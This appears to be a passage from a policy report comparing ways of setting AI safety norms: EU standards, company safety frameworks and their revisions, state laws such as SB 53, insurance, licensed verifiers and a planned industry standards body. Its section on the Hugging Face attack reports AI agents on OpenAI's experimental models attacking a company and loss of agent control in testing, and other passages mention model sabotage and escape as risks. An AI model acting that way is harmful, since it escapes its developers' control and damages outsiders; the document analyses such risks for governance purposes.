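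| | EN 18286 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Work starts | May 2023 | September 2024 |
| Time until there is an agreed or final text | 29 months | 9 months |
| Further time until the Commission approves it | 12 months | 3 weeks |
| From the Act's publication to a text | 15 months | 12 months |
| From the Act's publication to approval | 27 months | Under 13 months |

Measured from the first request, the code was far quicker to write than the standards. Measured from July 2024, when both groups had a published law to work from, the committee took only three months longer to agree on a text. Most of the remaining difference comes from the Enquiry, approval, publication and the Commission's review, which followed. A fair measure of the gap probably lies between the two, since the committee did useful work before the Act was final but had to redo some of it.

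The extra procedure had some value because national bodies could reject the text and anyone could comment on it. The European Parliament and national governments can also object to a standard after the Commission cites it. The code had fewer formal checks, but the public could follow its changes more easily because the Commission published all three drafts, while JTC 21's working drafts are confidential.

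Companies also get less from the code than from a harmonised standard. According to the Parliament's research note, only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, so a provider that follows the code in full may still have to prove that it complies with the Act. That probably helped the chairs finish the code, since companies had less to gain by fighting over the wording.

As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose models. If it does, the same companies could turn the code's open questions into fixed tests that protect them in court, and they will have stronger reasons to hold out than they had in 2025. By then many will have built their compliance systems around the code, which should make it easier to agree on a standard that follows the code closely than on one that starts again.

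## Company safety frameworks: a norm that spread by imitation and then by law

In the safety frameworks behind the EU's code, companies set out which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Companies, not a committee, wrote the first ones. Anthropic published a framework in 2023, other companies followed, and in 2025 California made frameworks compulsory for large developers.

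Safety frameworks spread quickly among frontier AI companies through the market. But the demanding promises in the first framework spread less successfully than the practice of having one. Anthropic has dropped its commitment to stop training a model if its safeguards fall behind, and OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without protections.

### From one company to sixteen

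Anthropic dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul that month to write their own.

As Pistillo describes the Seoul commitments, each company would assess its models' risks, define the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable without safeguards, and apply those safeguards. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Seventeen Chinese developers separately made similar promises.

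| Date | Step | Months since the first framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's framework | 0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's framework | 3 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework and the Seoul commitments | 8 |
| February 2025 | Deadline for the Seoul companies | 17 |
| August 2025 | European Commission endorses the code of practice | 22 |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | 24 |
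| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | 27 |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | 39 |

The first framework was followed eight months later by a pledge from 16 companies, while the European standards committee needed 29 months to agree on a text about quality management. This comparison overstates the market's advantage, because the committee had to settle on a single text and the companies never did. The first statute came 24 months after the first framework, which is not much quicker than a committee, but several companies were working under their frameworks in the meantime.

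In March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so at least four of the original 16 had missed the deadline.

The market alone did not spread these frameworks. Governments organised the Seoul summit, and in the pledge made there the companies agreed on a common outline before most of them had written a framework. Even OpenAI may not have imitated Anthropic, since it published only three months later and had probably started work before it saw Anthropic's text.

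Frameworks spread easily in part because they don't have to match. Companies can use different safety thresholds without making their products incompatible, whereas companies that commit to different modem designs leave some customers with the wrong one. AI companies therefore had no reason to hold out for their own wording. A framework also places little burden on a company until a model reaches one of its thresholds.

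Competition for staff may have helped too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company sets an example and market-like forces push others to match it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in it. This is plausible, especially for practices that applicants can see, but he is defending Anthropic's own strategy and gives no figures. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

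### What the frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds. A model reaches one of them if it could:

- significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind;
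- carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems;
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, particularly in AI.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely. At the second threshold, the industry recommendation would probably require security that can withstand well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

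OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two capability levels for each. At the "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development.

The table compares these promises with the minimum under SB 53.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | SB 53 |
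|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Four, defined in words | Two levels in each of three areas | The company sets its own |
| Safeguards | A plan for each threshold, plus regular reports on whether the benefits justify the risks | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The company describes its own |
| Outside review | Required in some cases | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible | The company explains how it uses outside assessors |
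| Pausing | Promised in two situations that depend on competitors | Development halts at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but it may adjust its requirements if a rival acts | No requirement |

Outside review is a limited check on Anthropic. The company must commission a review if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public version of its risk report leaves out important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Their comments can embarrass Anthropic, but they cannot block a model, because the chief executive and another Anthropic officer make the final decision.

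The AI Safety Index, an independent comparison by the Future of Life Institute, gave the frameworks low grades in 2024. In early 2025, Pistillo grouped researchers' complaints about the frameworks into three: they were too vague, they covered too few risks, and outsiders could not check them. OpenAI's first framework, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase that reasonable people could interpret differently. Anthropic's newer reporting rules give outsiders more to check, but its thresholds still rely on words such as "significantly" and "dramatic".

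Pistillo proposes that a standards body break each dangerous ability into the simpler skills a model needs first. Companies could then test for the same skills and compare results. A committee, rather than the market, would then set the hardest part of the norm, with the delays that committees bring.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic said in its original policy that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Its May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

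Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0. It argued, essentially as in the safeguard game, that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that competition had increased and there was little effective regulation.

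The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but accepts that the company had given people the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start if that was what it meant. The critic has the better argument about how people understood the promise. Outsiders relied on the main commitment, and that commitment loses most of its value if a company can invoke an exception whenever competition gets harder.

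The timing also looks bad for Anthropic. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. This does not prove that Anthropic dropped the promise because it was about to constrain the company. The person who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year.

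### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI had made its own requirements conditional ten months earlier. It may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its requirements secretly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

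The same revision replaced OpenAI's limit on releases with a requirement for adequate safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium risk". That limit already applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. A forum review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the new version as better organised but says it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

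Anthropic's current promises to delay apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold, and they depend on what its competitors are doing.

| Competitors | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| All that have or will soon have one can make strong safety arguments | It will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
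| At least one is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider pausing |

A promise to pause would put a company at the greatest disadvantage in the last case. That case may also be the most common, since leads at the frontier are usually short.

It can be reasonable for a company to make a promise conditional on its rivals' behavior, since that is how companies sustain a norm in the repeated safeguard game, but the company has to be able to see what its rivals are doing. Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor and admits that it will often lack enough information. If there are four competitors, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards and being able to prove it, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so a norm that depends on everyone can fail even when most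 companies behave well.

### Nine versions in 34 months

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, the last four within 19 weeks of version 3.0. No formal standards body discussed above revises a norm that quickly. The company can correct mistakes soon after it finds them, but it can also remove a requirement before meeting it becomes burdensome.

Some revisions loosened the policy. In October 2024, after finishing one round of evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced its teams to rush. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it began applying its next security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. It explained that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its safeguards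 than by stealing it.

Other revisions added obligations. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a list of safety goals and to report every three to six months on the risks of all its deployed models. In April 2026, Anthropic let its trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company met one of its public goals nearly three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards and comparing the system's results with those of its bug bounties. Public goals may therefore help get work done, though Anthropic chooses the goals and judges its own progress.

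The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to define a norm. A model can cross it in one way if AI doubles the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, a ninefold yearly gain from better algorithms and more computing power would have to become an 81-fold gain. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and changed it again in July, while a committee might need years to agree on one. Suppose human researchers alone could now achieve only a threefold gain, and AI raises it to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, but this does not count under the July version because overall progress is no faster than before.

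### How California and New York made frameworks compulsory

California's SB 53 turned much of this practice into law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that a government may lock in bad rules if it acts too early, but may leave people exposed if it waits. SB 53 therefore relies on company disclosures, which the state has some power to check. The report credits the law with inspiring similar ones in New York and Illinois.

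New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as in California, must register and publish a framework. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so other developers and researchers may learn little from them.

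According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue. Fines of this size may make a company file a report, but they would rarely make one delay a valuable model, and neither state requires such a delay.

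New York is still building the capacity to enforce the law. Its new oversight office hired its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

A company may also be able to keep its more ambitious promises from becoming legally binding, because the framework that binds it under SB 53 need not be its main safety policy. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU code, and said that its Preparedness Framework included practices beyond the legal requirements. Anthropic also uses separate documents to comply with laws such as SB 53.

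The federal government could still replace the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that Congress was considering a comprehensive AI bill in November 2026 but had not passed it, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

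### The Hugging Face attack

The first major test of SB 53 exposed a gap in it. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California Attorney General Rob Bonta says in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

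Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials nevertheless said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. New York's law has the same condition, so it might not have covered the attack either. Lawmakers wanted SB 53 to produce evidence about AI risks, but this definition excluded one of the most informative incidents of its first year.

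Bonta investigated anyway and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The court has yet to decide the case. If it finds that a company can be liable for misleading people about its safeguards, voluntary frameworks may have legal force even where no AI law applies. That would give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer and vaguer ones.

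### Did the norm spread, or only its form?

There is good evidence that a leading company's example became a general norm. Within two years of Anthropic's first framework, major competitors had published their own, the EU had built its code around the same structure, and California had passed a law, SB 53. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. It was easier for lawmakers to require frameworks once companies had shown they could write them.

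The more burdensome provisions fared worse. The leader withdrew its promise to pause, and OpenAI made its safeguards adjustable. New York removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk from its law before the law took effect. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions in the legislature after lobbying by the technology industry.

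This second reading fits the evidence better, with one important exception. Anthropic still promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. But it has already built those protections, so keeping them is less of a burden than stopping work on a new model would be.

Companies may also do more than they promise. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay in January if progress is unsatisfactory. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so the decision could be expensive. Yet Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may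 value caution, or may have taken the announcement as a sign that the model is unusually capable. The delay would be stronger evidence of a norm if a close competitor also held back a model that was ready to sell.

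## Insurers and competing private verifiers

AI companies copied each other's safety frameworks but not the most expensive promises in them. Two market designs are meant to give developers a reason to pay for safety that mostly benefits other people. In one, an insurer charges careless developers more or refuses to cover them. In the other, the state licenses several private bodies to check developers, and developers that pass get a benefit such as protection in court.

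### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer pays for accidents, so it has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a company, set conditions for cover, charge less for better safeguards, make the company bear part of each loss, and refuse a claim if the company broke the terms. But insurance also makes companies less careful, because someone else will pay (moral hazard). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in the answer, though it did not fund the research.

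Insurers have sometimes made an industry safer. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. A few large insurers could organise this far more easily than millions of drivers could. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes owners of commercial buildings who, after premiums rose, installed new roofs to get better rates.

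Insurers' record in cybersecurity is disputed. Tomei and colleagues believe that insurers have pushed companies to strengthen their defences by charging more for weak security or refusing to cover it. Critics of regulation by insurance, whom Trout cites, point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

Insurance can help most when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a developer has assets of $20 billion and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year. But the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so the safeguard would save it just $100 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs, and the developer would not adopt it.

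Now suppose the law makes the developer buy $30 billion of cover, at a premium equal to the expected claims. The safeguard cuts the premium from $300 million a year to $150 million. With the $100 million from before, it now saves the developer $250 million, which is more than it costs.

The developer wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because a disaster would bankrupt it with or without insurance, and the policy would protect only the victims. Trout therefore sees a case for a mandate, and cites studies of environmental damage which found that companies with little to lose take less care and that compulsory insurance can help.

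The insurer also has to see the safeguard. If it can't, the premium stays the same and the developer again saves only $100 million. Insuring the full $100 billion would then be worse than no insurance, since the developer would bear none of the loss.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Trout expects insurers to help most with large, rare accidents that hurt outsiders, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Unlike customers, outsiders can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere.

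An insurer might also reduce other problems in frontier AI. Companies are racing for market share, they underinvest in safety research that rivals could use for free, and one company's disaster would damage every company's reputation. Trout adds that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

Trout doubts that suitable insurance will appear without government help, and proposes a narrow mandate covering only catastrophic risks. Ideally, the few leading developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer that covered them all. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer it alone owned. A single insurer could fund shared research and wouldn't lose customers to a less strict rival. But this is far from a competitive market, and the developers would control the insurer that was supposed to discipline them.

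Some losses are too large for any insurer, especially if a model used by thousands of businesses fails for all of them at once. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, which pass such losses on to investors. Insurance that covers only part of a loss can still change a company's behaviour, as the $30 billion policy does in the example. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators buy a limited amount of private cover and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves.

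Insurers also have few past claims on which to base premiums. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90 percent. If the annual chance is 3 percent, it is still about 74 percent. Ten years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence of which figure is right, even though the fair premium is three times as high at 3 percent. An insurer could learn more from near misses and safety tests, but it would then depend on the tests that the rest of the industry is struggling to keep current.

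The hardest case is harm for which no court will hold the developer liable. Victims may be unable to show that a criminal used a particular model, or the law may blame only the criminal. If courts held the developer in the example responsible for a third of the harm, the safeguard would save the developer at most $167 million a year, however much insurance it carried, so it would still not adopt the safeguard.

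### AIUC-1 and the insurers that are pulling back

AIUC publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. AIUC wrote it with outside security specialists, lawyers and businesses, and revises it every quarter. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An independent auditor checks the controls of a company seeking certification, and testers try to make its agent misbehave. Early certificate holders include the software company UiPath and the voice AI company ElevenLabs, which also obtained insurance for its agents.

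A standard revised every three months could easily keep up with tests that last 14 months. AIUC can move this quickly because it doesn't need its competitors' agreement. But AIUC-1 mostly addresses harm to the businesses that use agents and to their customers, such as leaked data or false answers. Insurers have the least to add in this area, according to Trout's analysis. AIUC-1 is therefore better evidence that insurance can support a fast-moving standard than that insurance can restrain a frontier developer.

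Other insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks. In late 2025 several, including WR Berkley, sought regulators' approval to exclude AI from business policies, and standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability cover came into use in January 2026. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it, but a business whose policy clearly excludes AI knows that it needs a specialised one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to decide quickly on requests for exclusions, and to require frontier companies that sell to them to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

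### Licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. The government would specify the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar scheme voluntary and attaches a reward:

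1. The government licenses as many private bodies as it sees fit.
2. Each body develops its own technical standards and ways of checking them.
3. A developer chooses a body, or stays out and remains subject to the ordinary law.
4. The body verifies that the developer takes more care than the law normally requires.
5. The developer gets protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.
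6. The government oversees the bodies and can withdraw a licence.

Ball thinks that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several approaches to oversight should compete because nobody yet knows which is best. The verifiers would oversee the whole company and not just individual models, because developers now change models almost weekly. This design also avoids the war of attrition, since two verifiers with different tests don't have to agree on one.

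However, the reward in Ball's scheme conflicts with regulation by insurance. An insurer can discipline a developer only over harm the developer might have to pay for, and the scheme removes some of that liability. Reducing liability may still be worthwhile if the verifier requires safeguards that the threat of a lawsuit would not have produced.

### What became of SB 813

California considered a bill along these lines, SB 813, sponsored by the nonprofit Fathom. The legal reward shrank and then disappeared in successive versions of the bill (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

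| Version | Who would do the checking | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private bodies designated by the Attorney General for three years at a time | Certification is a defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| Next version | The same | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff shows otherwise |
| July 2026 | Auditors, using standards from a seven-member state commission | No special protection |
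| Signed in September 2026 | Auditors that a state agency has designated as experts | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case |

The commission was unpopular with industry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the state's Chamber of Commerce, which argued that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI. The Chamber contrasted the commission with established standards bodies, where thousands of experts work "over many years to develop consensus standards". It had a point about expertise, but frontier AI changes too fast for a process that takes many years.

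Legislators dropped the commission and passed the bill on 30 August by 67 votes to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* records. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September along with AB 1405, which CIO Dive says creates a state registry of AI auditors. By 2028, the agency must set criteria for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, and procedures for suspending them. It must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the law still relies partly on committees.

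Developers don't have to hire these verifiers, and those that do get little legal benefit. SB 813 therefore sets up a supply of verifiers without creating much demand for them. Demand would have to come from buyers, insurers or a gatekeeper such as a cloud provider.

Connecticut kept more of the original idea. Its pilot programme will approve up to five verifiers, and companies that pass will have supporting evidence if someone sues them, according to Fathom. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) gives December 2028 as the deadline for evaluating the pilot. Virginia has only ordered a study.

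A law signed on 6 July made Illinois the first state to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits could start on 1 January 2028 at the earliest, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own published framework, so a developer that promises less in its framework has an easier audit to pass.

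An early draft of a federal bill would have required audits twice a year by licensed verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, also includes independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached a floor vote.

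### The friendliest certifier that buyers believe

Both schemes let a developer choose who judges it. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled this kind of forum shopping in 2006. In their model, a seller wants a certificate to persuade buyers, and some certifiers are friendlier to sellers than others. Buyers know this and ignore a certifier that approves almost anything. The seller therefore picks the friendliest certifier that buyers still believe.

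In a simplified example with invented figures, an AI system is worth 3 to its buyer before counting any harm it does. Its expected harm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and only a certifier can measure it. Without a certificate, buyers would expect harm of 5 and refuse to buy.

A certifier that passes the safest 60 percent of systems approves those with expected harm of up to 6. Their average is 3, so buyers break even and are just willing to buy. If the certifier passed 80 percent, the average would be 4 and buyers would not buy even certified systems. Sellers choose the certifier, so they pick the one that passes 60 percent, although buyers would prefer one that rejected everything above 3. Buyers' scepticism still keeps the worst 40 percent of systems off the market.

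This discipline weakens when some of the harm falls on other people.

| Share of the harm that buyers bear | Systems passed by the friendliest credible certifier | Average harm per system | Part borne by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Safest 60% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 80% | Safest 75% | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | All | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | All | 5.0 | 4.5 |

If buyers bear 60 percent or less of the harm, they will buy any system, certified or not. A bank has good reason to ask whether a model leaks customer data, but much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon.

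Legal protection gives developers a reason to seek a certificate even when buyers don't care, but the certificate then has to satisfy only the licensing agency. If five licensed bodies have pass rates ranging from 50 to 90 percent, developers will go to the one that passes 90. The competition that Ball hopes will improve verification could therefore reward leniency, and the effective standard would be that of the most lenient body the state allows to keep its license.

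### The warning from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose which agencies rated them and paid the fees. Investors should have been sceptical, but many found the securities too complicated to assess, and financial regulations required some to hold highly rated assets. A top rating was therefore valuable even if it wasn't very informative. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

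Licensed AI verifiers could have the same weaknesses and even fewer clients. If a verifier has only two large developers as customers, failing one of them might cost it half its income. The final version of SB 813 lets verifiers charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

One reply from supporters of licensed verification is that the government can set targets for outcomes, so that a lenient verifier can't define safety to suit its clients. This works for frequent harms such as fraud, because the government can count them. For a disaster with a 1 percent chance each year, a careless verifier will usually look as successful as a careful one, so the government has to judge the verifiers' tests instead.

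The government can also revoke a verifier's licence. This threat is most credible when the verifier has broken a clear rule, for instance by hiding a conflict of interest. It is less credible when revocation would leave a leading developer, and everyone who relies on its models, without a valid certificate.

A third remedy is to make verifiers liable for careless approvals, so that they lose money if they are too lenient. But a small verifier, like the developer in the insurance example, couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so it would need insurance too. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would instead have given verifiers a liability shield. A shield might encourage more firms to enter a new profession, but it would remove one of the main reasons to trust them.

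### What a credible audit requires

Brundage and colleagues, including Ball and Trout, offer a more detailed answer to forum shopping, though not every co-author endorses every claim. Under their proposal, an auditor would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, for four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

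The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. Level 2 requires more confidential information and a broader look at the organisation, and the proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. These grades would help buyers and insurers judge how much to trust a certificate, which they can't learn from a simple pass.

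Audit findings would also expire when the facts behind them changed. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, look again after a major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Without these updates, an annual audit like the one in Illinois could be out of date within weeks.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal calls for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. It also recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen American financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

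Under these rules, the developer still pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on alternatives, and Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding. A pool could also assign auditors to companies, which would end forum shopping. Developers would then have no reason to reward a lenient auditor. However, auditors would have less incentive to compete by developing better tests, so whoever ran the pool would have to identify and reward good work.

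## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Whoever assigned auditors to AI companies would first have to decide which auditors were competent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would approve auditors, among other tasks. Unnamed sources say it is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Like the EU's committee, it would set norms by negotiation, but among far fewer people.

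### How a government plan became a private one

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

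Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that Trump administration officials were considering a similar idea, an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry.

That plan stalled, and the explanations come from unnamed sources. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 gives a fuller account in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* and attributes the failure to opposition from the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

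The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* says the three companies were already talking before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

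OpenAI has confirmed the talks, the participants and the source of the idea. Details of the body's name, launch date, tasks and candidates for its top jobs come from unnamed sources. The candidates reportedly include the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano are possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

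These appointments could matter a good deal, because an outsider with a casting vote could be a neutral tie-breaker between the companies. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, would be less obviously neutral than Barnes.

### Four tasks

李 lists four tasks for the new body:

- supporting tests by third parties before a company releases a model;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
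- working out how companies should carry out the promises they have already made voluntarily;
- creating a system for approving auditors.

Incident reporting is probably the easiest place to start, because companies already face different deadlines in California, New York and Europe. But federal officials are working on it too. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, ordered work on reporting mechanisms at its first meeting in October.

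The other tasks are harder. Turning promises into standards means choosing whose promises to copy, and each company will prefer its own. The companies would also help choose their own auditors, a conflict of interest like the one that made credit ratings less reliable.

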